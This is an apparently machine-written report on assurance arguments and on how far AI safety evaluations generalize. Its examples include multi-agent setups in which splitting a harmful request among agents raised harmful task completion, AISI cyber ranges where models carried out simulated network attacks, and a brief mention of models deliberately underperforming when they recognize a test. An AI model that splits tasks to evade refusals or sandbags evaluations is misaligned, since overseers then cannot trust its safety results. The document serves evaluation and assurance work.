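These findings have limits. Bias and sycophancy are mild compared with the harms that safety cases usually concern. Gringras also built most of the test software with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding that model reduces the map-reduce drop from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

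### Does it matter who speaks first?

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) claim that safety and fairness depend on how the agents are arranged to interact, not on the scale or alignment of the model. They gave four agents the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, and had them judge 5,760 invented credit applications. The agents spoke in turn and the last one decided. The researchers kept the roles and prompts fixed and tried all 24 speaking orders.

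With a model of 3 billion parameters (weights), the share of applications approved ranged from 67% when the risk manager spoke first to over 95% when the data scientist did. That is a large effect for a choice a programmer might make arbitrarily. Its exact size is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives a range of 59 points for small models, and it gives both 14 and more than 21 points for large ones.

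Model size also affected the results. When the four agents instead voted separately and another call to the model weighed their votes, the small model approved 95% of applicants with poor credit and 100% of those with good credit, which makes it useless to a lender. With the same topology, a model with 70 billion parameters approved 75% and 90%, so it could still tell the groups apart. Together with *ORBIT*'s finding that the choice of model was the largest factor, this is fairly good evidence that arrangement and model both matter and that neither can substitute for the other.

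### Learned defenders on unfamiliar networks

Topology can also change outside the agent, in the computer network it works on. In the CAGE Challenge, a public competition, software agents defend a simulated company network from an intruder. The network has three sections, which hold users' machines, important servers and a critical operational server. At each turn the defender receives an imperfect report on every machine and chooses an action, such as inspecting a machine, setting up a decoy or restoring a machine to a clean state. A perfect defense scores 0, and any other defense gets a negative score.

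Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues trained several defenders by trial and error in *Beyond CAGE* (2022). Their best entry came second in the competition with a score of about −57, compared with −95 for the organizers' own trained agent and −3,112 for one that did nothing. They averaged each score over 1,000 simulated games, so little of the difference between a good defender and an idle one was due to chance.

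When the team then changed the network, all the defenders did worse, by an amount that varied with the type of change. The defenders were sensitive to details of the machines and to the intruder's route. They also did worse overall against a new intruder, even though its strategy was less efficient than those they had trained against. The team had varied the intruder during training to avoid this sort of dependence.

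The format of the report that the defending agent receives suggests one reason. The report is a long string of ones and zeros in which each machine has a fixed place, so the agent can learn that a certain group of digits means trouble on the critical server without learning anything about servers. If an engineer then lists two machines in a different order, the network is no harder to defend, but the agent may restore the wrong machine.

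One remedy is to describe the network as a graph, with a point for each machine and a line for each connection, and to build the agent so that the order of the points can't affect its choices. Renaming the machines can't affect its choices either, as long as the description leaves out their names. This design alone wouldn't prepare the agent for an intruder who takes an unfamiliar route.

The 1,000 games are a sample of only one network for a claim about company networks in general, just as repeated runs of a single invoice job are a sample of only one job.

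### How predictable are the effects?

The largest effects of arrangement are about as large as any that a tester is likely to see. GPT-4o's completion rate on harmful coding tasks rose by 33 percentage points in a chain, and Qwen3-VL's rate on harmful browser tasks rose by 31 points with two specialists. By contrast, GPT-5.4 completed none of 160 harmful coding tasks alone, none in any of the ways Hagag and colleagues divided the work in a star, and two in the chain. Zero completions in 160 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.9% at 95% confidence, but not with an increase close to GPT-4o's.

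A model's result when working alone partly predicts how a team will behave. In the browser tests, the three models that completed at most 2% of harmful tasks alone never exceeded 7% in any arrangement, while the three that completed at least 9% alone all exceeded 30% with specialists. The pattern is less reliable on the desktop, where GPT-5-mini completed two of 44 tasks alone and seven in a chain. That rise could be chance, but a firm that relied on the solo result would have had no reason to test for it.

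The name of the topology predicts very little, since the worst arrangement changes with the task and the model. The information each agent receives seems to be a better predictor. It would explain the results for specialists that don't know the goal and workers that lose the answer options, and why the loss was much smaller when LangChain's workers saw the whole question. It doesn't explain every result, because restoring the options didn't help Llama 4.

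Gringras recommends that auditors check how many safety instructions reach the last agent in a system. The accounting firm could do this in an afternoon by reading the messages its orchestrator sends. If the rule against reusing old work never reaches the agent that fills in the reconciliation, the firm has found a defeater without running any jobs. The firm would still have to find out whether an agent that receives the rule follows it.

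The firm's original 1,000 jobs are badly suited to testing whether splitting up the agent made copying more common, because copying is so rare in them that even a rise from two cases to six could be chance. The firm would learn more from a smaller set of jobs that make copying tempting, such as ones with last month's nearly identical reconciliation in plain view.

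## When can a result be applied to a configuration that was not tested?

When the accounting firm split its invoice agent into three in May, it had 1,000 test jobs for the old arrangement and none for the new one. On a strict view, those jobs support no claim about the new arrangement. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* comes close to this view in holding that nobody may presume that evidence for one configuration, robot body or mix of tasks is still valid after a material change.

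If the strict view ruled out every difference between test and use, no test could support a claim about the future, because every use differs somewhat from every test. Even if the firm had changed nothing, the January invoices would have differed from those in its December test. Limiting the rule to "material" changes doesn't help much, because the firm still needs to find out whether its change is material.

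The strict view is right that a test by itself shows only how one configuration handled certain jobs. To draw any conclusion about January, the firm had to add that it drew the jobs at random and expected similar work. That was already an argument for applying a result to something untested. Random sampling is the best understood argument of this kind, but it doesn't cover a change from one agent to three. The firm needs a different argument for that, and sometimes a good one exists.

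Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that the literature on generalizing from experiments consists mostly of "threats", or explanations of what might go wrong. It contains much less about "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a result does carry over. Threats are safer to publish because listing them looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites criticism. In an assurance argument, that criticism is useful, because a reviewer can look for a defeater to a stated assumption but can do little with a general warning that results may vary.

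### Reweighting results for a new mix

Pearl and Bareinboim study transportability, which is whether researchers can take a causal effect from an experiment in one population and apply it to another where they can only observe. In their simplest example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, researchers can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by New York's ages:

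P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that somebody assigns the treatment rather than letting people choose it, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The sum runs over all age groups.

The same formula works for an AI system if its test and its use differ only in the mix of conditions that the testers measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security agent defends company networks in simulation. It fails in 1% of attacks on flat networks, where every machine can reach every other, and in 8% of attacks on segmented ones, where barriers divide the machines into zones. Flat networks made up 90% of the test but make up only 30% of the customers' networks:

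rate in the test = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%

rate in use = 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 8% = 5.9%

A vendor that advertised the 1.7% would understate the failure rate by a factor of more than three, even though every test was sound. The corrected figure is also uncertain, because it depends most on the type of network with the fewest tests. If the 8% came from 8 failures in 100 attacks, its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 15.2%. The rate in use could be anywhere from about 2.8% to 10.9%, even if the 1% is exact.

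Reweighting the test results can't give a failure rate for a type of network that nobody tested. Suppose 30% of the customers' networks are flat, 50% are segmented and 20% are run by a cloud provider, a type missing from the test. If the agent's failure rate was 1% on flat networks and 8% on segmented ones, those two types contribute 0.3 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.3% to the overall rate. The overall rate is 4.3% if the agent never fails on the cloud networks and 24.3% if it always fails there. Without further evidence, the vendor can only report that range.

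A few more tests would narrow the range a lot. If the other two rates are exact, the vendor can claim an overall failure rate below 10% as long as the agent fails on less than 28.5% of attacks on cloud networks. Nine trials without a failure are enough to support that at 95% confidence.

### When the measured condition is a stand-in

The formula assumes that the agent fails equally often on a given type of network in the test and in use. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily such an assumption can break. In their second example, the researchers recorded language skills but not age. Language skills vary with age but don't affect the treatment or the outcome. New Yorkers' language skills differ from those of people in Los Angeles. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the result from Los Angeles needs adjusting. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn language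 skills earlier, the result applies unchanged, and reweighting it would introduce an error. The recorded data fit both explanations, so researchers need to know why the skills differ.

Network type could be a stand-in for the real cause of failure. Suppose old machines that report their status late cause the agent to fail on 15% of attacks on networks that have them, compared with 1% on networks that don't. None of the flat networks had such machines, but half the segmented networks in the test did, which would explain the 8% failure rate on segmented networks. If all the customers' segmented networks have them, the failure rate in use is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 15% = 10.8%, not 5.9%. The vendor would have used the correct formula but applied it to network type instead of the presence of old machines.

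The system can also change the mix of networks it runs on. If a drug affects heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol, researchers can't weight its effects by the cholesterol levels of people who don't take it. Similarly, an agent that cuts connections between machines may turn flat networks into segmented ones. The vendor would then need to weight the test results by the mix of networks expected once the agent is running.

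To keep track of these possibilities, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and a square pointing to every variable that might come about differently in the two settings. Leaving out a square is also an assumption. Someone who draws no square pointing to "agent fails", for example, assumes that the agent fails for the same reasons, and equally often under the same conditions, in the test and in use. If squares point to every variable, the settings have no known mechanism in common, and no experimental result carries over.

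For the cases in between, a set of algebraic rules can determine whether a valid formula exists. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that this criterion is both necessary and sufficient for causal effects. If a diagram fails it, no formula will work, and the researchers need new data or stronger assumptions. The method can't check whether the diagram itself is right. This is a serious limit for AI agents, because nobody can yet list with confidence what makes a language model behave differently in two settings.

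### Four other arguments for applying a result

Reweighting requires a separate result for each condition. Other arguments don't, but each has its own requirements:

| Argument | What must be true | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| The tested case is harder | Whatever makes the test harder makes this failure more likely | The test is harder in one respect and easier in another |
| An equivalence test found no material difference | The testers set the largest tolerable difference in advance and ran enough trials to exclude it | They treat a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence that there is none |
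| Something outside the model enforces a limit | Every route to the harm passes through that control | A new tool or agent provides a way around it |
| The parts have guarantees that combine | Each part's assumptions hold in the new arrangement | Two parts rely on assumptions that conflict |

Engineers often test only the hardest case. A worked example in a brochure from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2026) concerns the tibial tray, a part of a knee replacement that attaches to the shin bone. Engineers use a computer model to identify the worst-case size for fatigue testing. If a tray of that size survives, the other sizes should too. The argument works because engineers understand how load and shape affect stress in metal.

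Conditions are much harder to rank by difficulty when the system is learned. A tester who ranked the intruders in the CAGE competition by skill would have expected the trained defenders to do better against the less efficient newcomer, but they did worse. The accounting firm can't assume an agent that handles 100-line invoices will also handle one-line credit notes.

### How much an equivalence test costs

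An equivalence test takes more trials than people may expect. Suppose the firm runs 300 jobs with the old arrangement and 300 with the new one, and finds three copied reconciliations in each. The observed difference is zero, but its 90% interval is about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. If the firm had decided to tolerate a difference of at most 1 point, it couldn't yet call the two arrangements equivalent. It would need roughly 540 jobs with each, and the observed rates would have to stay equal.

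The firm could instead test the new arrangement directly, and 299 jobs without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. An equivalence test is therefore a poor choice if the firm cares about only one failure rate. It makes more sense when the firm already has expensive evidence about the old arrangement, such as a year of audited work, and wants to keep using it. But the firm must also argue that two arrangements that agree on the tested measure will agree on everything else the old evidence covered. They may not, since some of Kaplan's altered copies of Qwen looked sound until reasoning was turned off.

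### Limits that don't depend on the model

The strongest assurance argument for an AI agent is often one that doesn't depend on the model's behavior. Srivastava wants every action a system can take to have a limit, enforced by a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's output. If a company's server rejects any refund above £100, it will still do so after the company replaces the model, rewrites the prompt or splits the agent into three.

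The evidence for such a limit must come from attempts to break it. Srivastava counts a safeguard only if it has worked under realistic failure, which is why the testers in the refund example forced requests through. The result of such a test is also easier to apply to an untested configuration, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The company would have to repeat the test after changing the payment system.

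This argument supports only a narrow claim. A server that blocks refunds above £100 would still let an agent pay 500 refunds of £99, a total of £49,500. Srivastava therefore also asks for limits on the rate, scope and duration of any failure. Even with all these limits, the company would know only how much money the agent could lose, not whether customers get the refunds they are owed. A new configuration can also let agents bypass the limits, for example if one of the new agents has its own login to the bank.

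### Guarantees that combine

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 meters per second. Its maker guarantees that in good light the camera will detect a person 3 meters away within half a second, and that with a load of up to 20 kilograms the brakes will stop the robot within 1 meter. The robot covers 1 meter before it detects the person and 1 meter while braking, so it stops 1 meter away from the person. The calculation applies to a warehouse where nobody has tested the robot, as long as the light is good, the load is within the limit and the person stands still.

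If the new warehouse uses 60-kilogram loads and the robot then needs 2.5 meters to brake, it will hit the person. The camera and brakes will both have met their guarantees, because the brakes' guarantee did not cover that load. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes the general problem that individually reliable or verified parts can form an untrustworthy system because their assumptions, interfaces or constraints are incompatible. Backup parts can also fail together if they share software, calibration or a power supply.

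Language models rarely come with guarantees as precise as these, and their assumptions tend to be hidden. A model that refuses harmful requests in a test does so when it can see the whole request. An orchestrator that splits the request among several agents breaks that assumption, which may be why some of the teams that Hagag and colleagues tested completed more harmful tasks than a single agent did. A record of good behavior by each of the accounting firm's three agents would be weak evidence for a claim about the team, unless the firm also checked what each agent needs to see to behave well.

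### How engineers judge whether validation applies

Simulation engineers face the same question when they compare a computer model with a physical experiment and then use it for a different design. V&V 40, the ASME standard for computer models of medical devices, treats the model's applicability to the new use separately from its accuracy in the experiment. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that two gaps matter, one between the conditions of the experiment and those of the use, such as the size and material of the device, and another between what the experiment measured and what somebody wants to know. For example, engineers may validate a model of a hip implant by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a bench, then use it to predict how living bone will change around the implant in many different patients.

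Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied V&V 40 to the titanium plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. They bent four flat plates with eight holes in a laboratory and compared the results with a simulation. They then used the simulation for longer plates with 10 and 12 holes, which they never tested physically, and for curved plates with eight holes, which they did test. The table gives the simulation's error for stiffness and for yield force, the load at which a plate starts to bend permanently:

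| Plate | Error in stiffness | Error in yield force |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 8 holes | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Curved, concave position | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Curved, convex position | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Flat, 10 or 12 holes | Not measured | Not measured |

The error in yield force more than doubled when the shape changed. It was still within the 10% limit that Park and Lee set for the curved plates, where the simulation only supplemented physical tests, but it exceeded the 5% limit they set for the flat ones. Good agreement between simulation and test in one configuration therefore didn't show how well they would agree in a closely related one.

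For the longer plates, the simulation predicted a change of less than 0.2%. The best reason to believe this is that the test bends only the part of the plate between the rollers, which stay the same distance apart however long the plate is. The testing standard also allows plates of different lengths to count as one sample if they have the same cross-section. The simulation adds little to this mechanical reasoning. Park and Lee gave the highest grade to the match between the quantities they measured and those they wanted to predict, but only the second-highest of four grades to the match in conditions. They set out to use the simulation as the sole evidence for the longer plates, but concluded that a regulator would need physical tests before relying on it alone.

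V&V 40's grades show gaps, but they don't determine how large a gap is acceptable. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues, 2017) breaks that judgment into smaller questions. An engineer lists the differences between the experiment and the intended use, then asks whether the model is still suitable given each difference. If the experiment heated an implant in a tank of salt water and the intended use involves a patient in an MRI scanner, the engineer has to explain why the tank is a good enough substitute for a body.

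The accounting firm could use this method for its three agents, but it couldn't cite the standard as authority for doing so. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024) is a webinar on guidance that builds on V&V 40. The guidance covers models based on first principles, such as the laws of physics, and excludes pure machine learning. That boundary is sensible because Park and Lee could explain why extra length wouldn't matter, whereas the firm has no comparable theory of why an extra agent wouldn't.

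### Reusing a record of past operation

A long record of safe operation is expensive to build, so companies want to keep using it when they move a system to a new setting. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticize the usual practice of either counting the whole record or discarding it. Several industries accept a new system or setting if it is no worse than an existing one. American medical device law, for example, calls a version of this standard "substantial equivalence". But these rules don't specify how much an old record should count if the assessor is only fairly sure that the new setting is no worse.

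Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which a self-driving car has operated through the winter and will now operate in the same city in summer. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios, and starts with these beliefs:

- For each season, there is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios.
- There is a 90% chance that its failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter. Adverse scenarios, such as rain in the dark, make up 9% of summer driving compared with 14% in winter.

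The calculation then finds the lowest confidence in the claim compatible with these beliefs and the driving record. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 84.4% if the car has no winter record, and 89.9% if it also has 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 120 summer ones.

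More winter driving eventually stops helping because it can't remove the 10% chance that summer is worse. After that, the assessor can make progress only with summer driving or better evidence about how the seasons differ. This seems right as a general account of old evidence, but the exact figures may be too optimistic. With no winter record, the formula from Zhao and colleagues gives 82.7% for the same beliefs, not 84.4%, and the paper omits the proof of its own result.

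The 90% figure also needs justification. Having fewer adverse scenarios is evidence that summer is safer only if the list of those scenarios is complete. If summer brings crowds of cyclists and the list covers only weather and light, the failure rate could rise even as the number of listed scenarios falls.

If an old log shows two failures but not their types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for each possibility (neither, one or both were dangerous) and using the lowest.

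Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car unchanged and leave software updates for future work. The accounting firm therefore can't use their method to work out how much evidence its old agent's record provides about the three new ones. The method could help if the firm kept the old agent and took on new clients with shorter, simpler invoices, because the firm would then have some reason to think the agent would do no worse on the new work.

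## How should an argument state what its evidence does not justify?

Suppose the accounting firm's director reads the original argument, the one about a single agent and 1,000 test jobs, and isn't convinced. What the firm should do next depends on the kind of doubt. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute sort defeaters by the part of the argument they attack:

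| Defeater | What it attacks | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | An auditor finds 30 copied reconciliations in 1,000 jobs from real use |
| Undermining | The evidence | The scoring script misses copies whose rows are in a different order |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The count is right, but the agent recognized the test jobs as tests |

Only a rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the claim is false. The other two leave it unsupported, though it may still be true. In R-BED's terms, the auditor's discovery makes the claim "refuted", while a faulty script makes it "unresolved". People confuse these verdicts. A vendor may answer an undercutting defeater by saying that nobody has caught the agent copying, which doesn't restore the missing support. A critic who finds a bug in the script may say that the agent copies, but the bug doesn't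 show that it does.

### Answered, accepted or open

In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein build confidence by removing reasons for doubt instead of collecting favorable cases. Suppose the claim is that a lamp will light when somebody presses the switch. Knowing that it lit 100 times before is little help if the bulb has since burned out. It is better to list what could go wrong and check the bulb, the power and the wiring. Someone who has checked only the bulb and the power would record their confidence as 2|3, meaning two doubts eliminated out of three identified.

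This score is a tally, not a probability. A trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one, and 3|3 covers only the doubts that somebody thought of. If an electrician then raises a doubt about the fuse, the score becomes 3|4 although nothing about the lamp has changed. The list of doubts is therefore more useful than the score.

Assurance 2.0 also lets reviewers attach a defeater to any part of a case. If the authors refute it, the defeater and the reply stay in the record, so later readers can see that the question was raised. If the defeater is right, the authors have to change the case. If they can't remove a doubt but judge its consequences to be minor, they can accept it as a residual doubt and give their reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend writing counter-cases, which argue against the claim, because people trying to justify a system tend to notice the evidence in its favor.

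The firm's record might look like this:

| Doubt | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The script misses reordered copies | Answered | Staff hid 100 reordered copies among the results, and the script found them all |
| New suppliers may send unusual invoices | Accepted until March | The director accepts the risk because a person checks the first ten invoices from each new supplier |
| The agent works differently when it recognizes a test | Open | Nobody has compared its work with and without signs of a test |

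In eliminative argumentation, this would score 1|3 (one of three doubts eliminated), because accepting a doubt doesn't eliminate it. If the firm marked the second doubt as answered, the next reader would assume somebody had tested the agent on new suppliers. The firm could also easily hide an awkward problem by marking it "accepted", so the entry should record who accepted the doubt, why, and until when.

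### What AISI claimed about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

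AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to the network. Most of the qualifications in that sentence correspond to a condition of the test:

| Wording | Condition of the test |
|---|---|
| "At least capable" | Results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt |
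| "Autonomously" | Nobody helped the model during an attempt |
| "Small, weakly defended and vulnerable" | The range had built-in weaknesses, no active defenders and no defensive tools |
| Access to the network | AISI gave the model access at the start |

AISI claimed only that the model can do this, and a single success is enough to show it. Three successes in ten attempts leave the success rate very uncertain, but that uncertainty hardly affects the claim.

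A claim that the model could attack well-defended companies would have faced an undercutting defeater. The test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alerts, so it did not have to avoid detection. In a real company, a security team might have disconnected it after ten steps. For this reason, AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

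The conclusion still goes slightly further than the range alone supports, because all ten attempts were on the same network and the claim is about "systems". Other evidence helps fill that gap. The model also succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks in a separate set of hacking challenges, so its skill wasn't limited to one network.

### How the wording changed by December

AISI soon tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, and in May its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The number of successes had doubled, but the network was the same, so the scope of the claim hadn't widened. If anything, the wording became stricter, since AISI now described its ranges as "undefended" instead of "weakly defended". AISI also listed what the evidence doesn't establish, including how these abilities would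 carry over to defended, real-world systems. A later AISI post on open-weight models repeated that the ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts.

By December, AISI had a harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

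| Evaluation | Kind of network in the claim | What AISI left open |
|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview | Small, weakly defended and vulnerable | Well-defended systems |
| May, newer checkpoint | Small and undefended | Defended, real-world systems |
| December, the two Astra models | Simulated and hardened, with no known attack path | Real networks, and networks with an active security team |

AISI could widen the claim because it had changed the condition that limited the earlier one. Zero Energy had encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated endpoint protection, which detects attacks on individual machines. But it still had no security team, human or AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so the claim still excluded networks defended by one. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies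 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

The December test also needed an exclusion that AISI hadn't planned. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login credentials, but they skipped part of the attack. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test the next version of the range from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

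These limits are easy to lose when others retell a result, and listing them carefully at the end of a report does little good if the sentence people quote has none. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time of the fastest run, but according to the article, the median run took about three times as long. Mathur describes Zero Energy as a "small, weakly defended company network, but with stronger security controls", although the first half of that phrase is AISI's description of The Last Ones.

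The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do under test conditions, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could all improve the results. But the findings are not a floor for attacks on real companies, because the missing security team, the unintended head start and the older security patches all made Zero Energy easier than it might have been. An exclusion is more useful if it comes with a note on whether the missing condition probably made the result look better or worse.

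### Why a failure shows less than a success

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. About a month later, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which would have disproved a claim that Mythos Preview could not do it.

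The two kinds of claim need different evidence:

- "The system can do it" means that it succeeds in at least one setup.
- "The system cannot do it" means that it fails in every setup that somebody could realistically use.

One genuine success proves that a system can do a task. The claim that it can't do the task covers many possible setups, and a failure tests only one of them. That failure may also have a cause unrelated to the ability in question.

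A token budget can cause a model to fail a task it is able to solve. AISI capped a set of narrower hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens each to keep results comparable over time. Six of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the cap, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Limited tools can also cause failures. AISI used a simple scaffold for these tasks and acknowledges that a stronger one would raise the success rates.

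A model may also fail a test by chance. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, yet it would still be dangerous if used by an attacker who can keep trying.

A success can have defeaters as well. The model may have found a leaked answer, or the scoring script may have counted an incomplete attack. The faulty router in Zero Energy is a milder example. The models still succeeded, but they showed only that they could carry out attacks that start inside the network. Successes are stronger evidence than failures because somebody can check each step in the record of a successful attack, whereas no record can show what a model that failed would have done with more time.

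This asymmetry is a problem for safety cases that rely on a model's inability, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2024. The developer has to show that the testers tried hard enough for the model's failure to count as evidence of inability. The testers could raise the token budget until the results stop improving, which hadn't happened at 100 million tokens. They could also start some attempts beyond the obstacle that stopped earlier ones, such as in the industrial part of Cooling Tower, and let a skilled person help when the model gets stuck. The developer would also need a reason to think the model wasn't deliberately underperforming because it recognized the test.

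Even then, a claim that a system cannot do something can quickly become outdated. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. A developer making such a claim should therefore name the checkpoint, budget and tools behind it and set an early date for retesting.

### Writing an exclusion

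A useful exclusion names the condition that nobody tested, explains why it could change the result, and says what would settle the question. It also needs a status, because readers tend to take silence as a pass. Here are three exclusions from the Zero Energy results, with one condition that AISI did test for comparison:

| Condition | Why it matters | What would settle it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
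| A security team that responds to alerts | It might disconnect the model partway through | Runs with a team on duty | Not tested |
| A start outside the network | The model would have to break in first | Runs from outside, with the router fixed | Not tested |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets | The models' goal was to obtain such a secret | Runs on machines where the feature works | Not tested |
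| Automated endpoint protection | It might detect or block the attack | The 23 completed runs had it switched on | Tested, and the models succeeded anyway |

The third entry shows why the reason matters. AISI turned off Credential Guard because it worked badly with the range's nested virtual machines. "Some Windows features were disabled" would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from it that one of those features was designed to protect the kind of thing the models were trying to steal. The feature might not have stopped the attack, so the exclusion shouldn't imply that it would have.

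An argument sometimes needs the status "tested, no clear result" in addition to "not tested" and "tested and failed". It better describes Mythos Preview's April result on industrial equipment, because the model never properly reached that part of the test. If a report put a zero in a table instead, readers could conclude that the test had shown the model lacked the ability, when it had left that question unanswered.

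No list of exclusions can be complete, and a very long one would bury the important entries. The list should include conditions that could plausibly change the result, especially those a reader might assume the test covered. It can leave out conditions that nobody expects to matter, such as the fictional company's name.

The same method can repair a claim that is too broad. Consider the statement "AI can now break into hardened company networks." A bounded version would be:

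*In tests that AISI published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards disabled, obtained the administrator's password hash for the research section of one simulated, hardened company network in 12 of 12 runs. It started with unintended access to internal services. AISI did not test it from outside the network or against a security team.*

A password hash is a scrambled form of the password. "Obtained the hash" is a better description than "took over the company", because AISI's goal required the hash.

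The second statement, "Claude Mythos Preview cannot attack industrial control systems," errs in the other direction:

*The checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April 2026 did not complete the Cooling Tower range within 100 million tokens per attempt. It got stuck in the IT sections, so its ability to attack industrial equipment remains unknown. Attempts that start beyond those sections would help to settle the question.*

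Both versions are too long for a headline. A headline with room for only one limit should give the one most likely to change a reader's decision. "AI model beats simulated network that had no security team" is about as short as the original and much harder to misread.

### How well do published evaluations disclose their limits?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, is the best available comparison, but it covers only benchmarks about chemical and biological risks. It applies STREAM, a reporting standard for such benchmarks, to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM's criteria include whether a report states which exact model version the developer tested and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

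Of 23 criteria, at least one report partly met 16 and fully met eight. That combines the best parts of all three. The best-documented single benchmark in each report met far fewer, even counting partial credit:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met by its best-documented benchmark |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. One of these requires concrete falsification conditions, which are results that would show the developer's conclusion to be wrong. Leaving them out is a serious flaw in an assurance argument, because the reader can't tell what evidence would change the developer's mind. The other criteria include example questions and a full account of how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, which a reader would need to judge whether a low score means the model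 can't do the task.

Missing details can change what a result seems to show. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test about fixing problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer. When the test's makers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to register the improvement, so the finding of no difference applied only to that version. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, but not how the choice might affect the result.

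The comparison leaves out red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. Deciding whether a report met a criterion also took judgment, though two analysts independently scored most of the benchmarks and the developers could challenge the results. The reports came out before the standard did. They were among the most detailed of their time, so typical disclosure was probably worse. The comparison doesn't show how much disclosure has improved since.

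Some overclaiming starts when people assume that a system's records can answer a question just because the records exist. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests for this mistake with 64 synthetic cases about decisions by AI agents. In each case, a scoring rule has to judge whether the records are sufficient to establish facts such as who acted, with what authority and under which policy. Solozobov degraded the records in eight ways. For example, a log might survive but lack some of what an investigator would need.

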